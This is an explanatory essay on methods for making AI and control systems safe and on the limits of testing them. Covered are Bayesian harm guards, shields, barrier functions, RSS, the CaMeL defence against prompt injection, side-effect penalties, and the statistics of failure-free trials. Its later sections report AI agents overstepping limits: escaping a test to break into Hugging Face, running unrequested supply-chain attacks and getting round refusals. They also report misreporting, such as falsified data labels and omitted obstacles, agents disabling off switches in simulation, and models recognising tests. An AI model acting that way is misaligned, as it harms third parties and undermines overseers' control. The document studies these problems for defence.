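Even an expert may not know which model of the world is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guard that considers many theories and blocks an action if a plausible one predicts too much harm. Each theory starts with a *prior*, the probability that the guard gives it before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, its probability in the light of the data, which is proportional to

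*prior × probability of the data according to the theory*

Suppose that the guard has three theories about an action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The products add up to an average risk of 6.3 per cent. A guard that used this average and had a limit of 10 per cent would allow the action, even though the action does harm half the time if B is true. Bengio and colleagues' simplest method instead finds the theory with the largest product, which is B, and uses B's prediction of 50 per cent as the bound.

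They prove that this bound eventually becomes reliable if the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. With enough data, the true theory will have the highest posterior. Any theory with a larger product must then predict more harm than the true one, so the bound cannot be too low. But the theorem does not show how much data is enough. If C is true and the guard still has too little data, the bound of 50 per cent is too low.

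An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its observations are usually not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. The guard keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts as its bound. With α = 0.05, the guard drops C, and the bound is 50 per cent. With α = 0.005, it keeps C, and the bound rises to 90 per cent.

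If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, this bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Data produced by the true theory rarely count heavily against it, and Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of its posterior ever falling below δ times its prior is at most δ. Unless that happens, its posterior stays above α, so the guard keeps the theory and the bound is at least as high as the true risk.

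The guard's set of theories therefore has to include the true one, and the user needs to know how small that theory's prior might be. If the prior is one in 1,000 and the user wants 99 per cent confidence, α has to be below one in 100,000. The guard may then keep a great many theories, some of which predict disaster from harmless actions. The guard also needs data about harm and accurate posteriors, but exact posteriors usually take too much computation.

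The method has an advantage if an agent might tamper with the sensor that records harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when the sensor records it. Both fit the data equally well until the sensor first fails, so with a small enough α, the guard very probably keeps both until then. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guard can block the first attempt to tamper.

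### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guards on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features increased the reward, and the agent had to learn which of the 1,024 possible lists was right. The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. Each of the 10,000 runs lasted at most 25 pulls.

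With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost every lever, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guard rejected few levers and the agent often died. At values in between, the guard did about as well as one that used the average risk, but sometimes allowed more deaths for less reward. The method designed for independent observations was about as cautious as the guard with a low α.

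Each list had a prior of one in 1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above that, including at the settings that gave the agent the most freedom in this experiment. Guards with a large α usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. Their estimates were often too high overall, but mainly because they overestimated the risk of safer levers.

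Even a guard that had the true list allowed many deaths when its limit was 10 per cent per pull. An agent that took this risk 25 times would have about a 93 per cent chance of dying. A limit on each action therefore has to account for how many actions the agent will take.

Bengio has proposed a "cautious scientist" AI to apply such methods to realistic problems. Neural networks would generate theories that explain the data, preferably in a form that people can inspect. The system would also assign probabilities to several formal interpretations of a safety rule written in ordinary language. Dalrymple and colleagues place such a world model at level 2, or level 4 if it passes further checks. But the theorems assume exact posteriors, and the networks would only approximate them. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the danger that an agent might learn to exploit errors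 in the risk estimates.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, began a programme based on these ideas in 2024. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had £59 million of backing. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies what the AI proposes.

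In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme, and moved £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help.

Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, also judges in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She wants the programme to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose messages once travelled on dedicated wires but now go over the internet. A firewall is much easier to verify than a DNA synthesiser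 that must never make anything harmful, because the firewall's specification can be about messages and needs no model of the human body.

ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change is not evidence that proofs about the physical world are impossible. The programme, which ends in late 2027, still plans to extend its tools to physical systems. One method is to have an AI system search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that establishes a property and is easier to check than to find. The bound of 15.25 milligrams is a simple example. At that level, the patient's body clears at least as much of the drug in an hour as the pump can deliver. Finding a certificate by hand for a power grid with a neural controller may be hopeless, but a neural network could propose one for a small, trusted program to check.

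Ammann expects less from proofs about subjects such as epidemics and the climate, where scientists are unsure what causes what. Researchers may have to verify that a model of these subjects is consistent instead of correct. A consistent model of an epidemic could still leave out a way the disease spreads, so a proof based on it would not guarantee that a policy was safe.

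## Limits built into the design of a system

A developer who cannot model everything a system might affect can still restrict what the system can do. Some restrictions are physical, like the governor on the pump's motor, but most are programs placed between a learned component and the world. Other designs leave the system free to act but change what it gains from acting.

### Shields

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trying actions and seeing which earn the most reward. It learns partly from its mistakes, which is unacceptable if a mistake means a collision. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues therefore put a program called a *shield* between the agent and its environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace any unsafe action the agent chooses. The second method also works for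 an agent that has finished training.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The agent must never let the tank overflow or run dry. To limit wear, it must also wait at least three seconds between opening and closing the valve. A filter that checked only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because the level could reach at most 99. But the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

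An algorithm finds such limits by treating control as a game. The developer supplies a specification and a rough model of the environment. The environment may make any move the model allows, however unlikely, and the agent loses if it ever violates the specification. The algorithm finds every state from which the agent can guarantee that it never loses, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to another such state. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

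Alshiekh and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee that an agent with a shield never violates the specification, during training or afterwards, provided that the model includes everything the environment can do. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action might lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

The algorithm counts any event outside the model as a win for the agent, so the proof doesn't cover anything that happens after such an event. If a pipe bursts and 5 litres a second flow in, the tank can overflow even though the shield is working correctly. A developer can allow for this with a vaguer model, but that gives the agent less freedom. If the inflow could be as high as 10 litres a second, the shield could not let the agent open the valve when the tank held more than 69 litres.

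In a simulated driving task, an agent without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while one with a shield never crashed and learned faster. In the video game *Seaquest*, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the agent's performance. Both were small simulated worlds with simple rules. The shield also has to stay on after training, because the agent may still choose unsafe actions. It has no reason to stop choosing them if it receives the normal reward when the shield corrects it, and even punishing those choices does not guarantee that it will stop.

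A shield works the same way whatever the agent's reasons, so it prevents intended, foreseen and accidental violations of its specification. It has no effect on harm that the specification leaves out.

### Barrier functions

This kind of shield needs a model with a finite number of states, but the amount of drug in a patient's body varies continuously. For such systems, engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the system's state that is positive or zero where the system is safe and negative where it is not. The controller may take only actions that satisfy

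*dh/dt ≥ −αh*

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The inequality limits how fast the system can approach the edge of the safe region. At the edge, where h is zero, the system may not move outwards at all. The inequality implies that h(t) is at least h(0) × e^(−αt), so a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it.

Suppose that more than 12 milligrams of the drug is dangerous, and that a patient with x milligrams in her body clears at least 0.2x milligrams an hour. Let u be the rate at which the pump delivers the drug, in milligrams an hour. With h = 12 − x and α = 1, the condition becomes

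*u ≤ 0.2x + (12 − x)*

The pump may deliver up to 12 milligrams an hour when the patient has none of the drug in her body, 7.2 when she has 6 milligrams, and 2.4 when she has 12. The last rate is no more than her body clears. If a learned controller requests more than the limit, a filter reduces the request to the limit. The pump cannot measure how much of the drug is in her body, so it would have to use an upper bound on that amount, which makes the limit stricter.

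The difficult part is choosing h so that the controller always has a permitted action. Suppose a car is approaching a wall, and an engineer takes h to be the distance to the wall in metres. With α = 1, the car's speed in metres per second must not exceed that distance. The car may therefore travel at 30 m/s when it is 30 metres away, but to continue satisfying the condition it would have to brake at 30 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. A better choice is the distance d minus the stopping distance,

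*h = d − v²/2b*

where v is the speed and b is the braking that the car can rely on. Braking at b then keeps h constant, so the car always has a safe action. The proof still depends on b, and on an icy road the true value may be much lower. A computer that checks the inequality only at intervals also needs a margin for what happens between checks.

Like a shield, a barrier function protects against harm from either a learned controller's errors or its aims, but only for the hazard that h measures. It restricts the controller little when the system is far from the edge of the safe set, and more as the engineer's assumptions become more cautious.

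### An advanced controller and a simple backup

When a learned controller is too complicated to verify, an engineer may still be able to verify a simple one. In the *simplex* arrangement, the learned controller runs the machine most of the time, and a monitor switches control to the simple backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not return it to safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a version called *black-box simplex*, in which the verifier only has to show that the machine will remain *recoverable*, meaning that the backup could still return it to a safe course. This requires predicting only a short time ahead, such as two steps, rather than proving that the learned controller will always be safe.

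Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at a constant 20 m/s, the backup brakes at 4 m/s², and the monitor checks every half-second. The backup needs 50 metres to stop. With 65 metres left, the advanced controller may continue, because the backup would still have 55 metres after another half-second. At the next check, continuing would leave only 45 metres, so the backup takes over, regardless of why the advanced controller was driving towards the wall.

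The guarantee can last indefinitely, even though each prediction covers only a short time, because the car always has a verified way to stop. It holds only if the backup works, the short prediction is right, and the advanced controller cannot interfere with the monitor. The last condition matters most for intended harm, since a controller that aimed to cause a collision would have a reason to disable the monitor. A verified kernel such as seL4 could isolate the monitor from the controller.

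How much performance the system loses depends on how often the monitor intervenes and how useful the backup is. A car can usually stop and a pump can return to a low, steady rate, but an airliner needs a backup that can land it. No backup can undo some actions, such as an AI agent publishing somebody's medical records, so the monitor would have to block them in advance, as a shield does.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

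Other drivers are harder to allow for than a fixed obstacle, because they brake, swerve and make mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by other cars cannot rule out a collision, and that it could avoid being surrounded only by staying parked. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), therefore requires only that the car never cause a collision and that it be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

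RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas. The car must not run into anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, and must take care where it cannot see well. It must also avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B*

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

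Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 kilometres an hour. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates by at most 3 m/s² and brakes by at least 4 m/s², and the front car brakes by at most 8 m/s². While responding, the rear car travels up to 15 + 0.375 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s. It then needs 124.03 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 56.25. The safe distance is therefore

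*15 + 0.375 + 124.03 − 56.25 ≈ 83 metres*

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is an invariant argument, like the one for the pump's hourly total. In RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The rear car then has ρ seconds to respond, after which it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not start again until the gap is safe. The gap was safe just before the danger began, so this response is enough to prevent a collision. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous situation in the journey.

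When many cars are nearby, the computer can calculate the greatest acceleration that each one allows and stay within the lowest limit. This works because RSS's rules never force a car to accelerate. If a rule required the car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that no collisions occur between cars in the direction of travel. It also describes a way to turn the verified model into Python code for simulations while preserving the proof.

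The safe distance depends on the assumptions. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 94 metres. If the front car might stop instantly, it needs 139 metres. But if the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², 21 metres is enough. Drivers often learn to leave a two-second gap, which is 60 metres at this speed, so other cars may move into an 83-metre gap and force the rear car to drop back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since extremely cautious ones would stop traffic from flowing normally.

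Even with perfect values, the proof shows only that the car will not be to blame for a collision. If a speeding lorry hits it from behind, the passengers are hurt just as badly as if the car were at fault, and the collision still counts in crash records. "Cause" here means something close to legal fault. Under the but-for test, the car's presence would also be a cause, because the collision would not have happened without it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that there would be no accidents if every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, but cars will share the road with careless people for a long time.

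The proof also assumes that the car knows where everything is and how fast it is moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting each object with at least two independent sensing systems. If each system missed a dangerous object once in 32,000 hours, and the misses were independent, both would miss it about once in a billion hours. Fog that blinded both systems would break that independence, and so would an adversary who disguised an object from both.

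The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposes letting a neural network drive while simple, verified code blocks any command that breaks the RSS rules. This code would stop the network from running into the car in front, whether by mistake or because the owner ordered it to. The proposed guarantee excludes pedestrians who jump out unexpectedly and drivers who deliberately exploit the car's caution. The essay argues that nobody blames a human driver for missing a stop sign that somebody else has removed. That is a fair standard for assigning fault, but the guarantee still does not protect passengers from malicious drivers.

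### Permissions for language-model agents

AI agents that read email and use other programs are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Training a model to ignore such instructions makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, instead limits what the text can affect. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes the design as using two language models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it in a fixed format. Each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may have access to it, and ordinary code checks the labels against a policy before the agent uses any tool.

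Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send her tax return to a stranger. The privileged model plans to read the invoice and pay it, but never sees the invoice's text, so the instruction cannot add a step to the plan. But the attacker could also change the account number, which the quarantined model would then extract. The agent would follow the correct plan and still pay the attacker unless the policy blocked the payment, for example by requiring the user to confirm any account number from an untrusted source.

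CaMeL is meant to guarantee that untrusted data cannot choose the agent's actions and can reach a tool only where the policy allows. This protects against outsiders who intend harm. It does not prevent misuse by the user, because CaMeL trusts the user's request and handles a fraudster's request like any other. It also does not prevent accidents in which the privileged model misunderstands an honest request.

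The restrictions make the agent less useful. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and they attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They propose letting an agent list calendar events after a basic check, but requiring the user's confirmation before moving a file and several approvals before sending money. Too many confirmations are dangerous, however, because people start approving them without reading them. Using two models also makes the agent slower and more expensive.

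Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, identify several remaining gaps. A user may paste in a request that an attacker wrote. A summary of a document may repeat a hidden instruction, and the user may follow it. Information can also leak through a *side channel*, such as timing or error messages. For example, if a plan contacts a website a secret number of times, anyone who can read the website's log can learn the number by counting the visits, even though it was never sent as data.

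Tallam and Miller propose closing the first two gaps with filters that look for suspicious phrases, but an attacker can reword a phrase, so the filters guarantee nothing. They also observe that CaMeL's safeguards rest on benchmark results, and they recommend something stronger, a machine-checked proof of *noninterference*, the property that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs except through approved channels. Such a proof would rule out leaks through timing and errors only if it modeled them explicitly.

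An agent that keeps information between requests is also vulnerable because text it saves today may influence what it does next week. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by writing a complete plan before any tool runs, so that code can check in advance where data will go. Anything the agent saves keeps its labels, and the planner never reads the contents. Tests on a new version of AgentDojo with several requests in sequence showed both delayed attacks and a loss of usefulness from strict enforcement. Some loss seems unavoidable, since an agent with a fixed plan cannot freely adapt when it finds something unexpected.

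### Removing the reason to influence people

Restricting a system's actions helps little when nobody can specify which actions are harmful. A recommendation program may get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable, but a list of the tastes people ought to have would be very hard to write and probably unethical to enforce. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world such as users' tastes *delicate* because it is hard to define a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. They propose removing the agent's incentive to control it.

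Their method changes how the developer scores actions in training. The developer uses a simulation to estimate how the delicate part of the world would have developed under a default action, then scores the agent's action as if that part had developed that way. If the agent changes a user's tastes, it gets no credit for any extra clicks that result.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The *path-specific objective* scores the agent as if the person were still on the path, so pushing him gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The agent adapts to the delicate part of the world, in this case the person's position,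 but does not manipulate it to earn more reward.

The method applies Ward and colleagues' result that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. Farquhar and colleagues cut that path in the model used for training. This removes the incentive for one kind of intended harm, but the agent's actions still influence people in the real world and can harm them as a side effect. For example, a program with no incentive to change a user's views will still show her articles that radicalise her if those are the ones she is most likely to click on.

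Farquhar and colleagues observed a milder form of this in a simulation in which users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Their objective slowed how fast users' preferences changed without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But the preferences still changed, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method keeps people safe only if their preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that preferences are stable.

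The developer also needs a correct causal diagram and must decide which parts of the world are delicate. Experiments generally cannot measure the required effects beyond a single step, so the developer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Training also has to produce an agent that pursues the objective, and the causal diagram cannot show whether it has.

### Penalties for side effects

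Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, target unintended harm directly. At each step, the agent receives

*reward − β × (deviation from a baseline)*

where the baseline is a state of the world used for comparison and β sets the size of the penalty. Weld and Etzioni's planner needed a list of things to leave alone, but this method does not. If a vase stands on the shortest route across a room, the agent walks round it, because the time saved is worth less than the penalty for breaking it. An agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward is large enough.

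One way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent could still return to the baseline, but if it cannot, the penalty is the same whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead use *relative reachability*, which is how much harder each possible state has become to reach, averaged over all states. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck, made more states unreachable than pushing it sideways, so the agent took the slightly longer route that kept the box movable.

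The choice of baseline is more difficult, and each option can lead to bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when it began | It takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It saves a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward, then puts it back to break |
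| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | It spills coffee in a car it is driving, because doing nothing would have meant a crash |

The first two failures occurred in simulations. In the sushi restaurant, the agent treated the customer's meal as an irreversible change to prevent. With the vase, the penalty continued as long as the world differed from one in which the vase had broken, so the agent caused the vase to break. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems because it penalises each action only once. Krakovna and colleagues note that the car remains a problem. On a winding road, letting go of the wheel for a moment leads to a crash. If that crash is the default outcome, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee. A better default would be to follow the road, but they see no easy way to define such a default for every task.

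Applying the penalty to the recommendation program would raise the same difficulty. If the baseline were the user's tastes when she joined, the program could reduce its penalty by stopping her from changing her mind after talking to a friend.

The penalty can also affect whether people can switch the agent off. In another simulation, agents with an inaction baseline disabled their off switch when the penalty counted only losses in what they could reach or achieve. They left the switch alone when the penalty also counted gains, but that version discourages improvements to the world.

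These penalties do not provide a guarantee, because a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β by testing eight values against a score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designer really wanted. A developer who had such a score for the real world would have little need for the penalty. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so a million states would require a trillion comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues consider this calculation intractable for anything more complex than their small grids.

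## Tests and controlled trials

Engineers who cannot prove that a system is safe can still run it many times and count its failures. If they find none, the evidence that the system is safe is stronger the more trials they ran and the more closely later use resembles those trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. It passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find which failure rates a clean record makes implausible, a statistician sets this probability to 5 per cent:

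*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent. "Confidence" here means that if the true rate were above 3/n, at least 95 per cent of such test series would include a failure.

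The same rule applies to hours of operation and to miles driven by driverless cars. To show by testing that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without one, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would need 340 years. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

The pain-relief pump has an easier target of one overdose in a million treatments, but testing it would still take 3 million treatments of 72 hours each, or about 25 years with 1,000 pumps. Showing that a single part fails in fewer than one treatment in 1,000 takes only 3,000 treatments, which the same pumps could complete in nine days. Engineers therefore prefer to test parts and, where the parts fail independently, multiply their failure rates.

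### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. The paper examined ways of avoiding such long tests.

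One possible short cut is a *reliability growth model*. Programmers repeatedly test a program until it fails and repair the fault, then extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six versions of a program. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. For six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

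Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, which then vote on each output. Like the pump's lockout and flow sensor, the versions would have to fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

They found one exception. A program that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. This does not help with aircraft, because flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second. Somebody also has to determine whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

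*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also concluded that requirements for the most critical software are often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. Combining test results with other evidence raises the limit of what can be demonstrated but doesn't solve the problem. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) explains that the earlier work was prompted by requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours.

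A clean record is weak evidence about the distant future. Suppose an engineer initially regards every failure rate as equally likely, then sees t hours of operation without a failure. The probability of another t hours without a failure is only one half. To be 99.9 per cent sure that the next hour will be free of failures, she needs to have seen 999 hours without one.

Such software may be as reliable as the requirement demands, but testing cannot establish that. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, even though another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

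Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and a developer can run many copies of an AI model at once. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recently ran hacking tests in which the median run took 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At that price, 3 billion hours would cost about $34 billion, and a million copies would finish in four months. This is expensive but no longer out of the question, so the number of hours may be a smaller obstacle for AI than the assumptions behind the 3/n rule.

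### Three assumptions that AI systems break

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes 20 scenarios and runs each of them 500 times without a failure. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. But if the scenario largely determines whether the model fails, the tester has in effect made only 20 observations, and the bound is about 15 per cent. Lowering it would take new scenarios rather than more runs of the same ones.

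Counting test results also assumes that the system stays the same. A repair makes a new system, so strictly the count starts again from zero. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model that changed during the assessment. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the same benchmark. Variants with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. The testing did some good, but OpenAI knew which failure to fix, so the later refusals are weaker evidence about requests outside the benchmark.

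Finally, the trials have to resemble real use. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it tested the model on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past conversations with AI agents (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model complete it, while another language model imitated the responses of the software tools. A third model then compared each imitation with the original run and tried to pick the original. It chose the imitation 42.6 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent would have meant that it could not tell them apart.

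An automatic monitor flagged 34 of the new model's runs (0.063 per cent) and 73 runs of the older GPT-5.6 Sol for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged no runs of either model at its highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader plan against people's wishes.

The monitor raised no such flags in 54,218 tasks, which puts their rate below about one in 18,000 by the 3/n rule. At a million tasks a day, that bound would still allow up to about 55 flags a day. It applies only to plans that the monitor can recognise, and only to tasks like those of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside users ask for different things.

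### Two tests of the same temptation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model that was stuck would again exceed its authority. It selected the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the figures as 48 per cent and zero.

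AISI tested a related situation and got the opposite ranking. It gave models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the network, so the tested models could not reach real systems, and AISI ran the tests without the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. Some of these were *supply-chain attacks*, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the still older GPT-5.5.

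| Tester | Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks a planted target while stuck on a hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Tries to get round a warning or a refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI | Causes an unintended outcome in deliberately confusing office tasks, with the usual rules about asking first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Apollo Research | Falsifies data labels in simulated research | 36% | 0.17% |
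| AISI | Completes an unrequested supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Four of the five comparisons favour the newer model, but a single violation refutes the claim that a model never exceeds its authority, and AISI found many. OpenAI's count of zero is still correct, because it covers only two planted services in one kind of task. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its warning that an absence of failures in these tests does not show how the model will behave elsewhere. AISI's result refutes the claim only for the model without its filters, and a claim about the whole product would need a separate test.

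Small changes in the instructions also made a large difference. In early figures from AISI that OpenAI published, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds. The count fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, which gives an upper limit of about 1.3 per cent on the failure rate. That is still too high to serve as a guarantee for the people whose software was at risk, and users won't always write clear instructions.

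Tests are more useful for stopping a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Failures that are common enough to matter show up quickly, so OpenAI did not need billions of hours of testing to reach this decision.

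In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that this model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. Comparing two models does not bound how often either one does harm.

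Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is difficult for a similar reason. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. AISI warned, according to Engadget, that such results show a model's minimum abilities, because a different test might have revealed more. A developer who argues that a system is safe because it lacks the skills to do harm therefore has to allow for skills that the tests missed.

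### Models that recognise a test

A test is also weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a low rate of deception partly because it detected that it was being tested.

Apollo found mentions of being under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at its second-highest level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. In OpenAI's more realistic simulation of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 9.6 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

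The 3/n rule gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n(1 − r) tests are then informative, and if they are otherwise typical of real use, the bound becomes

*3 / (n(1 − r))*

If r is 50.6 per cent, the bound only doubles, and the testers can make up for it by running twice as many tests. If r is 99 per cent, the bound is 100 times as high.

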